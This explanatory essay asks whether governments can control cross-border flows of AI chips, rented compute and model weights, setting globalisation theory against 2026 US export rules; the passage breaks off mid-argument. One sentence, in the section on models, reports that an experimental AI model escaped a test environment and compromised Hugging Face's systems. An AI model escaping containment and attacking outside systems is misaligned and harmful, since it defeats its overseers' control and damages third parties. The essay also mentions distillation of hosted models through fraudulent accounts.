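# Whether national governments can control cross-border flows of compute, chips and AI models

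## What it means for a government to control a cross-border flow

Governments have long claimed the right to decide what goods, money and people enter and leave their territory. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added three flows: the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, the computing power that owners of those chips rent to customers in other countries, and the trained models. The United States and China both try to regulate some of these flows, but how far any government can succeed is disputed.

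Much of the dispute comes from the physical differences between chips, compute and models. A chip is an object that someone has to make and ship, and an official can in principle count it and turn it back. Rented computing power, or "compute", is a service. A customer in one country sends instructions over a network to chips in another and receives the results, and no object crosses a border. An open-weight model is a file of trained parameters, or weights, that its developer has published and that anyone can download, run and pass on.

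*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares chips, published information and trained models by excludability, meaning how easily a holder can keep others from using a thing. Chips rate high because their holder can disconnect them from the network or the power supply. Published information rates low because copies keep circulating after the original website removes the file. Trained models rate in between, which seems right because many are never published. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and the provider can cut off customers, who reach it through a website, app or programming interface.

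### What "control" means

People who argue about whether states have lost control often mean different things by it. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) the American political scientist Stephen Krasner separated four meanings of sovereignty, in the course of arguing that states had never been as sovereign as many supposed. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, restated them:

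- Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control movement across its borders.
- Domestic sovereignty concerns the authorities inside a state and how well they can regulate what people do there.
- Vattelian sovereignty, after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. The 1999 book has "Westphalian" for the same idea.
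- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which brings with it the capacity to sign treaties.

Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", and a country that hosts a large data centre under foreign management may have some of these goods without the others. Its interdependence sovereignty depends on whether it can decide which chips come in and who abroad may use them. Its domestic sovereignty depends on whether the managers obey its inspectors. If the managing firm's home government can order the centre to turn a customer away, the host has lost some Vattelian sovereignty, though other states still recognise it and sign treaties with it. Some of the goods do affect one another. Krasner observes that a state that cannot keep drugs out will probably struggle to police their use at home, and the same reasoning applies to a model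 file.

Interdependence sovereignty is the kind of sovereignty most at stake with chips, compute and models. Krasner treats it as purely a question of whether states are able to control what crosses their borders. In his view globalisation may have weakened that control, but nobody contests states' right to exercise it. This describes chips fairly well, but it fits rented compute less well, because the right to control it was itself in doubt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on this kind of remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's powers, and notes that BIS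 had earlier pressed Congress for a new statute, apparently on the premise that it needed one.

A government's control over a cross-border flow can reach three levels. At the first, the government has legal authority over the flow. At the second, it can also enforce that authority, which takes inspectors, information and the cooperation of companies. At the third, the control also achieves what the government intended.

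Governments often have the authority to restrict a flow but lack the capacity to do it. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA algorithm, a mathematical method of encryption. Officials could make rules about the algorithm but could not stop it from spreading. A government can also have the capacity to stop a flow and still not achieve its aim, which is easier to overlook. For example, it might stop every shipment of a chip but fail to hold back a rival's AI industry because the rival learned to make its own chips or rented them elsewhere.

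How much leakage is acceptable also depends on the control's aim. A modest amount of smuggling may not matter much if officials want to slow a rival down for a few years, but a single leaked copy of the weights could be enough to defeat them if they want to keep a dangerous model from every criminal. Seizures of smuggled chips are therefore weak evidence of whether a government has control unless one knows the aim, and the text of a statute is even weaker evidence.

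The wider argument about state power dates from the 1990s debate over globalisation, which Held, McGrew, Goldblatt and Perraton sorted into three camps in *Global Transformations* (1999). Hyperglobalists hold that global markets and networks have taken effective control from national governments. Sceptics think that globalisation is overstated and that governments remain the decisive authorities; a sceptic in this sense may support or oppose export controls. Transformationalists believe that globalisation rearranges state power without ending it. Martell objects in *The Third Wave in Globalisation Theory* (2007) that the transformationalists' own qualifications concede much of the sceptics' case.

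### From chip design to trained model

Where a government can intervene depends on who carries out each step of making a model. The market shares below come from Sastry and colleagues and date from 2020 to 2023.

Nvidia, an American firm with over 90% of the market, designs most of the graphics processors (GPUs) used in AI data centres. It sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' orders. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, which had about 90% of the contract market for such chips in 2020, while Samsung of South Korea had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

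Finished silicon is then packaged and tested, often by specialist contractors, and regulators treat this stage as a separate checkpoint. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule tightens the checks that both foundries and packaging firms must make when they handle chips from designers the US government has not approved.

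The chips then go to a data centre, where an operator links thousands of them to work as one machine. The largest operators that rent out capacity outside China are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, and many AI developers own few chips and rent from them. The developer uses the machine to train a model, which can take tens of thousands of chips and produces a set of weights. Running a single copy of the model takes far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen on the 2024 estimate, although serving millions of users takes many copies.

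A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain that few firms control and that others cannot readily replace. Lithography is the clearest case, followed closely by advanced fabrication. Because there are so few firms, only a few governments have direct legal power over them, chiefly those of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Later stages involve more parties, and their products are easier to move. After a developer publishes a model's weights, the chokepoints still limit who can train the next model or run the published one on a large scale, but they do little to stop someone with a modest set of chips from using it.

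### Measuring computing power

A rule against exporting "powerful" chips needs a numerical measure of power. The US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs a little under 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 16,000. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed and its TPP is the same, which is why the formula includes bit length.

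Researchers usually add up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A building with 300 chips, each two and a half times as powerful as an H100, holds 750 H100e. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when chips are going to a data centre that will give certain foreign companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch's conversion, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

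The H200 shows a weakness of TPP as a measure. It has the same peak speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but it has more memory and moves data in and out of it faster, which makes it better for many AI tasks. Sastry and colleagues list memory and the speed of the links between chips among the other specifications that officials can measure. H100e totals based only on peak speed also fail to reflect differences in memory size and speed.

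### The legal tools

An export control is a law that requires government permission, called a licence, to send goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. Governments can require a licence for a whole country, a type of use or a particular recipient. The November 2026 rule does the first two. It requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that the risk of diversion there is high. Diversion means that a legally sold chip is passed to a buyer or country that the rules forbid. The rule also requires licences for data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS can also notify a single firm in writing that a particular transaction now needs a licence.

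The Entity List restricts exports to particular recipients. It names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed party the goods specified in its entry needs a licence, and BIS often reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

These powers would be of limited use if they covered only goods leaving American ports, since TSMC makes most of the chips in question in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain goods made entirely abroad, if the maker used American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Chip factories everywhere use American tools and design software, so a Taiwanese foundry may need a US licence to fill a Chinese order even though the seller, the buyer and the chip have never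 been in the United States.

Under the US rule on deemed exports, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer can therefore export technology without anything leaving the country, for example by showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

In June 2026 the US government applied this logic to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic replied that it had no feasible way to block only foreigners at short notice, and it switched the models off for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) calls it novel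 to treat a model as an item under export law, and to treat giving access to one as an export. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). While the order lasted, there was little doubt that the government could enforce it, since one company held both models on servers it could shut off. But American customers, whom the order did not cover, also lost access.

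### Which government's law applies

A state needs an accepted basis for claiming that its law covers a person or event. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of data centres outside the United States, discusses two relevant ones. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are.

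The two principles often give two governments a claim to the same building. If an American company runs a data centre in Brazil, Brazil has a claim because the building is there, and the United States has one because the operator is American. A third country may assert a claim on behalf of users whose data the centre stores. The United States and China have both backed such claims with laws that oblige their companies to hand over data on official request, wherever in the world it is stored.

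The foreign direct product rule fits poorly with both principles. A Malaysian company that rents out chips in Malaysia is neither American nor in America, and the US bases its claim on the origin of the technology in the chips. The US can argue that the rentals affect its security, which is a form of the territorial argument, but other governments need not accept it.

According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a good legal claim turns into actual control depends on enforcement power, the cooperation of companies and existing agreements between states. The November 2026 rule relies heavily on companies. American officials cannot walk into a data centre in Johor and read its customer list, but they can require the exporter to find out who the customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre's refusal to supply enough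 information is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before it ships anything. The operator has a reason to cooperate because it will want more chips.

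## The hyperglobalist case: chips, compute and models outrun governments

The November 2026 rule relies on data-centre operators answering an exporter's questions, which they do because they want more chips. An operator who could get chips another way would have much less reason to answer. Hyperglobalists expect markets and networks to keep creating such alternatives until governments' legal powers have little practical effect.

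Hardly anyone has called themselves a hyperglobalist. *International Political Economy, the globalisation debate and the analysis of globalisation discourse* (Berry, 2008) traces the label to Held and colleagues, who in 1999 applied it to books by free-market economists and Marxists that described or predicted the death of the nation state, a position they wanted to distinguish from their own. Held and McGrew write in *The Great Globalization Debate* that no single author fits either of their similar labels, "globalist" and "sceptic". Hyperglobalism therefore combines the views of writers who disagreed about much, including whether the change was welcome.

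### Ohmae, Strange, and Johnson and Post

The management consultant Kenichi Ohmae gave the argument its best-known form in *The Borderless World* (1990). He argued that economic activity had become global and that national governments could do much less to steer it. According to ReviseSociology's teaching summary, *Kenichi Ohmae, The Borderless World* (2017), one of his reasons was that governments can no longer control the information that comes into their countries, so they cannot control demand.

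Ohmae argued in *The End of the Nation State* (1995) that closing a border defeated its own purpose, though he did not claim that officials had lost the power to do it. Governments assert control over their economies to make their people better off, he wrote, but "the global economy punishes twinging countries by diverting investment and information elsewhere", where the twinges are reflexes of sovereignty. He expected barriers against information to leak from the start and eventually to fall. He also thought that national labels on products had lost most of their meaning. For example, if an American company made chips in Malaysia and sold them in Osaka, the sale might count towards the American share of the Japanese market but would not appear in US export statistics. Much of his evidence consists of examples like this, and Berry calls it anecdotal.

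Ohmae welcomed the change. Singapore had no farmers, he pointed out, yet its people ate better and cheaper produce than the Japanese did. He saw national governments mainly as inefficient distributors of wealth, and he believed that well-informed consumers no longer trusted them to improve their lives and wanted direct access to the global economy. His view implies that governments use their control of trade badly.

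Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, saw many of the same changes and was alarmed. In *The Retreat of the State* (1996) she argued that authority had passed from governments partly to large companies and partly to nobody, so that some of the work governments used to do no longer got done. Her essay *The Erosion of the State* restates the argument and attributes the decline to three causes: war and security matter less, governments cannot control the value of their currencies, and they are losing credibility as providers of welfare. She thought that people who denied the decline were also denying that something had to be done about it, and that big business would end up in charge.

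Her most urgent case was finance. Strange (1999) argued in *The Westfailure system* that money now moved across borders almost instantly and that national regulators lacked the reach and speed to prevent trouble. The political economist Eric Helleiner had pointed out that supervisors knew how to trace funds around the world. Strange agreed, but said that tracing was slow and laborious and that tax havens gave wrongdoers somewhere to hide. People could have much the same argument today about tracking chips. Strange did not expect the "Westphalian" system of sovereign states to collapse soon, but she did expect it to keep failing at things that people needed from it.

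In *Law And Borders*, the American lawyers David Johnson and David Post (1996) argued that efforts to control electronic information at a physical border would probably be futile, "at least in countries that hope to participate in global commerce". There was too much traffic to inspect, and a determined user could make his connection appear to come from somewhere else. US customs officials had generally given up, and claimed authority only over physical goods. A government that wanted to keep certain material from its citizens could either cut the country off from the global computer network or try to rule all of it. Johnson and Post compared this to a medieval lord's choice between keeping the silk trade off his land and claiming jurisdiction over the known world.

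They also doubted that governments had the right to do it. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over gambling on a foreign website because a resident of the state had reached it. By the same reasoning, they said, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place with its own law, to which territorial governments would defer unless their vital interests were at stake.

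These writers mean different things by a loss of control. Johnson and Post argue that officials cannot stop the flow. Ohmae argues that they often can, but lose more than they gain by doing so. Strange argues that regulators can act against particular banks and still fail to achieve their aims, because the activity as a whole extends beyond the reach of any one regulator. A government may lose control of chips in one of these ways and of models in another.

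### The argument step by step

The hyperglobalist argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The flow is cheap to move across a border and hard to detect.
- If a government blocks it, firms and users can relocate or find another route.
- A government that blocks it alone loses more than it gains.
- So governments lose effective control over the flow, whatever legal powers they keep.

The claims that the flow is cheap to move and that other routes exist are both empirical. The answer to the first plainly differs between a computer file and a crate of servers. The second takes time to check, because a blocked buyer may need a while to find a new supplier. The claim about costs is only partly empirical. Economists can estimate lost sales, but the benefit of a security control is usually a harm that did not happen, and two officials who accept the same figures may still weigh that benefit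 differently.

The conclusion also needs two assumptions, one of which is that governments will not act together. If the few governments with legal power over advanced chips all enforced the same rules, a blocked buyer could not buy them from another country. Strange at least defended this assumption for finance, where she found the international supervisors inadequate.

The other assumption is that governments mostly want prosperity. The governments in Ohmae's book assert their sovereignty to raise living standards, but officials who restrict chip exports to China want to slow a rival, and they may knowingly lose income to do it. Strange attributed the state's retreat partly to the declining importance of war and security, and that cause has reversed if security matters more again.

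### Models

Open-weight models fit the argument best, because copying them costs almost nothing and the developer cannot recall the copies. In 2026, American policymakers were considering measures that could effectively ban Chinese open models. JP Schnapper-Casteras, general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wrote for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that he doubted a ban could deal sensibly with cases such as an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, an American startup improving one, or someone in Europe hosting a version derived from it. He also recalled the campaigns in Washington against strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, neither of which ended in an outright ban.

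He also argues that a ban would hurt the country that imposed it, as hyperglobalists expect when a state acts alone. In July 2026 the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter in defence of open models. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. These founders' foreign competitors would still have those models after an American ban. The signatories have an interest in free models, so the letter is better evidence of what they would lose from a ban than of what the country might gain.

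A security incident in the summer of 2026 suggests the losses could go beyond startups. According to preliminary accounts, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an American open-source company. Hosted models blocked Hugging Face's forensic work on the attack, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

Hosted models are harder for hyperglobalists to explain. Johnson and Post noted that networks have their own borders, made of screens and passwords, which take little more than a few lines of code to set up. They expected the people who ran and used each online space to make its rules. But a government can give orders to whoever controls the passwords, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026.

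Users do get around these borders, as Johnson and Post predicted. Schnapper-Casteras mentions companies that use fraudulent accounts and proxy services to reach hosted models and extract their outputs on a large scale. The companies can then train their own models on those outputs, a technique called distillation. This gives them an imitation of the original model, but the provider still has the only copy of the weights.

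Berry's main objection to the free-market version of hyperglobalism is that it treats the global market as a structure that nobody has any real capacity to control or alter. The objection also applies to AI models. Open weights circulate because a developer decided to publish them, and before publication a government has only one company to deal with.

### Compute

Rented compute crosses borders as easily as any other network traffic. A customer turned away by one provider can try another in any country with spare capacity. Johnson and Post remarked that American customs officials had kept control only over physical goods, and that was still a fair description of US policy on rented compute until recently.

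In its November 2026 rule, the United States claimed limited authority over data centres abroad. Johnson and Post's argument implies that other governments will make similar claims over data centres that Americans use, and that customers will look for whatever the rule does not cover, such as smaller rentals or operators who do not need American chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that when countries regulate AI unilaterally, gaps open up between their jurisdictions, and circumvention tends to happen there. Host countries may have a reason to leave a gap open, because data centres bring investment. Tax havens limited what financial regulators elsewhere could do, and a country that welcomed data centres and asked few questions about their customers could limit BIS in the same way.

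Customers cannot rent compute just anywhere, though. Chatham House observes that American and Chinese companies own most of the large-scale infrastructure. A Chinese developer that wants thousands of the best chips at once has fewer providers to choose from than someone who wants to host a website.

### Chips

Johnson and Post conceded that governments could still stop physical goods at a border, so the hyperglobalist argument about chips rests on price. An advanced chip is small and expensive, so shipping adds little to what the buyer pays. An export control makes chips scarcer in the restricted country, which raises their price there and makes smuggling them in more profitable.

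Chatham House calls the grey market in chips lucrative and growing, and names Malaysia and Singapore as countries through which chips have allegedly reached China. It compares this trade to the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers have reportedly helped to expand despite export controls. The article hedges most of this with "reportedly" and "allegedly", and gives no figure for the number of chips.

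A high price on the grey market is also ambiguous evidence. It rewards smugglers, but it exists only because chips are hard to get. If controls had no effect, a chip would cost roughly the same in Shenzhen as in Singapore. The premium therefore suggests that controls have made chips more expensive without stopping the trade.

Neither Chatham House nor Schnapper-Casteras claims the hyperglobalist label or accepts the whole argument. Chatham House expects export controls to remain a key tool and grants that they limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. It wants governments to add controls, including checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and to share them with allies. Schnapper-Casteras would let Washington keep prohibited buyers away from advanced chips and large-scale computing. Both agree with hyperglobalists about particular leaks but believe governments can do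 something about them.

### Few factories and fixed buildings

The premise that other routes exist is weakest for chips. The investors Ohmae described could punish a government because they could invest elsewhere, but a company that wants the most advanced chips has almost no alternative to TSMC. Smugglers can reroute chips after they leave the factory, but the chips are still made in the same few places.

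Data centres are also hard to hide or move because they need a building, a large power supply and thousands of chips in one place. An operator who dislikes a new rule cannot take the site abroad. They can build the next one in another country, but will probably need chips from the same factories.

The American foreign direct product rule also attaches legal consequences to national labels, which Ohmae thought were becoming meaningless. His example was a chip made in Malaysia for an American company.

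The best hyperglobalist reply is that AI capability is what matters, and chips are only one ingredient of it. Chatham House outlines the argument that developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware, so limits on chips hold them back less and less. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong open-weight model at a far lower cost than its American competitors. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data rather than the most advanced chips.

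Suppose that training a certain model takes 16,000 chips today and better methods halve the number every year. After four years it takes 1,000. For those four years, a control that limited a country to 1,000 chips would prevent it from training the model. The control would then stop working, even if no one had smuggled anything.

This is a good argument against a government that hopes to keep a particular capability from a rival permanently, but a much weaker one against a government that only wants to stay ahead. Developers with 16,000 chips can use the same improved methods, and by the fourth year they will be training something stronger. The DeepSeek example does not show which case applies, because Chatham House does not estimate how many chips the company used or what it would have built with more.

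Hyperglobalists can also reply that chokepoints do not last, because cutting off a large customer gives it a reason to develop a substitute. Chatham House cites the Mate60 Pro, a phone Huawei released in 2023 despite American controls on 5G technology that should have prevented it. The phone shows that a determined company can get around a control on one product, but not that it can match TSMC on price or quantity, and quantity matters a great deal for AI.

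Hyperglobalists can grant that data centres stay where they are built, because customers can switch to ones in other countries. A government that drives foreign users out of its domestic data centres still has to worry about where they go next.

### What hyperglobalists predict

If hyperglobalists are right, the effect of each control should fade even when officials enforce it as hard as they can. The price of a banned chip in the restricted country should fall towards the ordinary price. New capabilities should take less time to spread from hosted models to weights that anyone can download. Sceptics think these price and time gaps will depend mainly on what governments decide and how much they spend on enforcement.

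Hyperglobalists also expect every government to lose control, including the American one. Transformationalists disagree because they think countries at the centre of a supply chain can gain power while others lose it. Hyperglobalists reply that using this advantage weakens it, because each country that Washington threatens to cut off starts looking for another supplier.

Sceptics think officials can relax a control and later restore it. Hyperglobalists think that by the time they do, buyers will have other sources and the new rule will restrict much less than the old one did. By April 2026, according to Chatham House, the Trump administration had relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 and put a 25 per cent tariff on the chip, so a later attempt to tighten the controls would test both predictions.

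## The sceptical case: governments still set the terms

Hyperglobalists such as Ohmae argued largely from examples, whereas sceptics wanted figures. The best known sceptics, the British academics Paul Hirst and Grahame Thompson, asked in *Globalization in Question* (1996) what a truly global economy would look like, then checked whether the world had one. Other sceptics argued that governments themselves had opened the borders, so it was odd to treat open borders as a defeat for the state.

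### National economies with links between them

Hirst and Thompson compared two simplified types of world economy. In an "inter-national" economy, the basic units are national economies linked by trade and investment. In a global economy, a single worldwide system determines what happens inside each country. *Spinning out of control* (1997), David Goldblatt's review of their book in Times Higher Education, describes markets in this second type as fully open and integrated, with multinational companies that have no remaining allegiance to a home country. The distinction matters for control because a company in an inter-national economy has a home government that can give it orders.

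They found that the world of the 1990s was much closer to the first type. Relative to the size of the industrial economies, trade and international capital movements in the decades before 1914 had matched or exceeded those of the 1990s, and far more workers had migrated. Trade and investment clustered around North America, Europe and East Asia, and multinationals did most of their business at home and in neighbouring countries. Hirst made the point about concentration more bluntly in *Globalisation*, a debate with Held published in 2002. He said that there had been eight great powers in 1914 and now there was the G8, with Canada in place of Austria-Hungary.

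The open economy of the years before 1914 helps the sceptics' case because it did not last. Hirst recalled that attempts to revive it in the 1920s failed, that Britain and Germany each lost about 40 per cent of their foreign trade in the 1930s, and that countries then competed for what remained by building closed trading blocs. A very open economy can therefore close again, partly through governments' own decisions. The damage was terrible, and Ohmae could fairly cite the 1930s as an example of states hurting themselves.

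The Australian political scientist Linda Weiss collected similar evidence. In *Globalization and national governance* (1999), she reported that in most developed economies about 90 per cent of production was for the domestic market, and domestic savings paid for most domestic investment. She made an exception for finance, where she thought genuinely global markets had developed, above all in foreign exchange.

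The sceptics' figures on national economies, in which 90 per cent of output stayed at home, do little to support their case on AI, because most countries import all their advanced chips. Their finding that a few rich countries dominate applies to AI much better.

### Who made the markets

Janice Thomson and Stephen Krasner argued in a 1989 chapter, "Global Transactions and the Consolidation of Sovereignty", that, contrary to the common view, international trade could grow only after states had established final authority over their territories, because merchants needed someone to protect their property and enforce their contracts. Hirst made much the same argument to Held. He said that long-distance trade was too dangerous without sovereign states and navies, and that "territorially exclusive government and world trade grew together".

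Cross-border flows seem to depend on government control, even though it can also obstruct them. Chip designers send their most valuable work to a foundry in another country, and they would be less willing to do so if no court protected it. Treaties between states are one of Hirst and Thompson's main reasons for calling the economy inter-national, according to a Times Higher Education review of the second edition of their book. The states that signed those treaties can amend or leave them.

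Sceptics also doubt that governments ever had the control they are supposed to have lost. Krasner's essay *Abiding Sovereignty* points out that states could never cut themselves off from the outside world or take their control for granted. Weiss similarly criticises nostalgia for the decades after the Second World War, when governments supposedly ran their own economies. She writes that they had some freedom to set interest rates only because they had agreed on a system of fixed exchange rates, which depended heavily on the United States. After the United States withdrew its support in 1971, the system failed and governments lost some of that freedom.

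Weiss's most useful contribution is to ask whether the constraint behind a supposed loss of control would exist without globalisation. Her example is government borrowing. Hyperglobalists say that global investors now punish governments that borrow too much. Weiss replies that investors do this because they expect inflation, and would do so in any well-developed financial market, including a purely national one. International markets may speed up the reaction, but she finds no evidence that they cause it.

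If an American developer published an open-weight model and the US government later wanted it back, officials would struggle to recover every copy from their own citizens, even if no foreigner had downloaded it. Much of the difficulty comes from publication, and borders add to it mainly by putting some copies under other governments' jurisdiction.

Weiss thought some states were more capable than others. *Globalization and the Myth of the Powerless State* (Weiss, 1997) contrasted Thailand, which let easy foreign money flow into property speculation before its currency crisis, with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which at a similar stage had steered investment into growing industries. *The Myth of the Powerless State* (1998) expanded the argument to book length. Strong states often promoted the international expansion of their own companies, she argued, so government policy caused some of what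 people called globalisation. A state that can do this has officials who know its industries well, and they would presumably also be better at enforcing an export control.

### Yahoo and the French court

In 1996, Johnson and Post argued that governments could not sensibly police electronic information at a border. Ten years later, the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu responded in *Who Controls the Internet? Illusions of a Borderless World*. They agreed that border guards were useless against data, but thought governments had little need for them.

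The book opens with a lawsuit that two French groups campaigning against antisemitism brought in Paris in 2000 against Yahoo, then one of the largest American web companies. People in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on Yahoo's American auction site, and French law forbids such displays. Yahoo argued that it could not tell which visitors were French, so obeying would mean removing the items for everyone and letting one country make the rules for the world.

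The judge consulted three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French visitors from their internet addresses, and close to 90 per cent by also asking visitors it was unsure about to declare their nationality. Yahoo was already showing French visitors advertisements in French, which weakened its case. In November 2000 the judge gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay. Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions in January 2001, but denied that the ruling was the reason.

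France had no power over Yahoo's American servers, and in 2001 an American judge ruled that Yahoo could ignore the French order in the United States, though a higher court later threw out the case. But Yahoo had a French subsidiary, and French officials could seize its assets. Goldsmith and Wu concluded that a government can control much of what its people do online by pressuring local intermediaries, the companies that stand between users and what they want, such as internet providers, search engines and banks. For example, American officials could not close offshore gambling sites, so they pressured the banks and payment companies that handled American customers' bets.

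A determined French collector could still find Nazi medals on another site. Goldsmith and Wu did not think this made the order a failure, because no law stops everyone. Tax authorities never collect everything people owe, and shops still sell books when pirated copies are easy to find. Most people will not go to much trouble to break a rule, so a government often gets what it wants by making the forbidden thing expensive or inconvenient.

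### What this means for chips, compute and models

For AI, the sceptical argument has three premises. Chips, compute and models all pass through companies, factories or buildings under some government's power. That government can make the businesses involved refuse a customer, even one abroad. And a control can work even if some people evade it. If all three are true, a government that fails to control one of these flows has usually decided that control isn't worth the drawbacks.

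Chips satisfy the first two premises most easily. Only a few factories make them, and buyers also depend on freight companies, banks, server makers and repair services, most of which have other customers they don't want to lose. Smugglers can avoid some of these companies, but at extra cost.

With rented compute, the data-centre operator is the intermediary. Sceptics would say that the customer is always using a data centre in some country, even though hyperglobalists are right that the customer can switch countries in an afternoon. Weiss made this point about the phrase "without regard to territory", which she thought could only mean "without regard to any *particular* territory". Electronic transactions also take place within some country's borders and under its laws.

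A hosted model resembles Yahoo's auction site, and in June 2026 Anthropic, like Yahoo, told a government that it could not easily separate the customers it had to refuse from everyone else. Anthropic had a stronger case than Yahoo, because the French court was concerned with people in France, whom an internet address can often identify, whereas the American order also covered foreigners working in California.

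Open-weight models are the hard case for sceptics. A government can still order download sites to remove a model, forbid cloud companies to run it and fine businesses that build it into their products. Most large companies would probably obey, but hobbyists and criminals would keep their copies. France could make Yahoo comply because Yahoo had a business there, but a developer with no staff, money or customers in a country would have no reason to obey its government.

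The third premise, that control can work without being perfect, fits chips well. If a developer needs 50,000 chips to train a model and tries to get 100,000, but enforcement stops 90 per cent of them, the developer gets only 10,000 and cannot train the model on schedule. The premise fails for a dangerous model's weights if a single copy leaks.

Chip controls also have to stop more persistent people than the French order did. The order was aimed at ordinary web users, who give up easily, while chip controls are aimed at well-funded developers with a government behind them. The Yahoo analogy therefore makes the sceptics' case look a little stronger than it is, though 100,000 chips are harder to hide than 100, even for a persistent buyer.

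### Production split across borders

The main criticism of Hirst and Thompson's history is that it compares the wrong things. Kobrin's *Economic Governance in an Electronically Networked Global Economy* (2012) accepts that trade and investment before 1914 were striking by modern standards. But most international business then consisted of selling goods and lending money to foreigners, whereas by the late twentieth century companies were organising production across borders. By the late 1990s, about 60,000 transnational corporations, with more than 500,000 foreign affiliates, accounted for about a quarter of world output. The ratio of trade to national income does not capture this change, and Kobrin argues that no comparison of quantities could settle whether the structure of the economy had changed.

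In *The Twilight of Sovereignty*, the banker Walter Wriston took the hyperglobalist view that when several countries each add part of a product's value, governments can disrupt the system "only at the risk of economic chaos". Few products fit this description better than an AI chip, which is designed in the United States and made in Taiwan with Dutch lithography machines.

Weiss replies that multinationals are less foreign than they look. By her figures, they produced some 40 per cent of world output in 1990, but their overseas subsidiaries and affiliates produced only 7 per cent. Kobrin's total is much lower for a later year, so the two must be counting differently. Still, the split between home and overseas output matters more here than the total, because a company that keeps its headquarters, research and most of its factories at home has a great deal to lose by defying its home government.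 Kobrin concedes that many observers see multinationals as national firms with operations abroad, and that such firms fit quite well into a world of states.

Kobrin's stronger argument is that by the 1990s no chip company could fund competitive research from sales in a single national market, even the largest. IBM, Siemens and Toshiba worked together on one generation of memory chip because developing it would cost an estimated $1 billion. He concludes that national markets in such industries have fused and are no longer meaningful units.

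Sceptics can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. A company that must sell in several large markets to survive needs permission from several governments, and each can set conditions, as France did with Yahoo. But a government that keeps its chip companies out of a big foreign market also reduces the income that pays for their next product. That is a reason to use export controls sparingly, but governments can still use them. The United States has restricted advanced chip sales to China since 2022 without causing the chaos Wriston described.

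The 1914 comparison is therefore weaker historical evidence than Hirst and Thompson needed. It shows that large flows and strong governments can exist together, but it is little help in understanding what happens when a single product depends on factories in several countries. Goldblatt, who later helped to write *Global Transformations* and so had his own position in the debate, also objected to their standard. If only a perfectly integrated market counts as globalisation, he wrote, "you will never find globalisation anywhere".

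Hirst and Thompson might also have been too hopeful about governments. A writer in the American socialist magazine Monthly Review agreed with them that the economy was still international and that nation states mattered, but thought they overestimated how willing and free national elites were to act independently. Held made the related point that politicians try to satisfy investors in advance because they fear how financial markets will react. Such a government may seldom use the powers it still has.

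### The wrong government

A government that wants to stop a transaction gains little comfort from knowing that some other government could. Weiss gives an example in the footnotes. From the 1960s, banks in Europe and Asia built up large markets in dollar loans and deposits, the "Euromarkets", which American banking rules did not cover. Although the dollars were in a sense American, the business was in London. Someone in Washington could have complained about this, much as officials now complain about American-designed chips in Malaysian data centres.

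Weiss, following the political scientist Ethan Kapstein, answers that each international bank is still ultimately accountable to one national regulator. This helps Washington only if the bank is American or its regulator wants what Washington wants. Sceptics have two responses for cases where the bank is foreign and its regulator disagrees.

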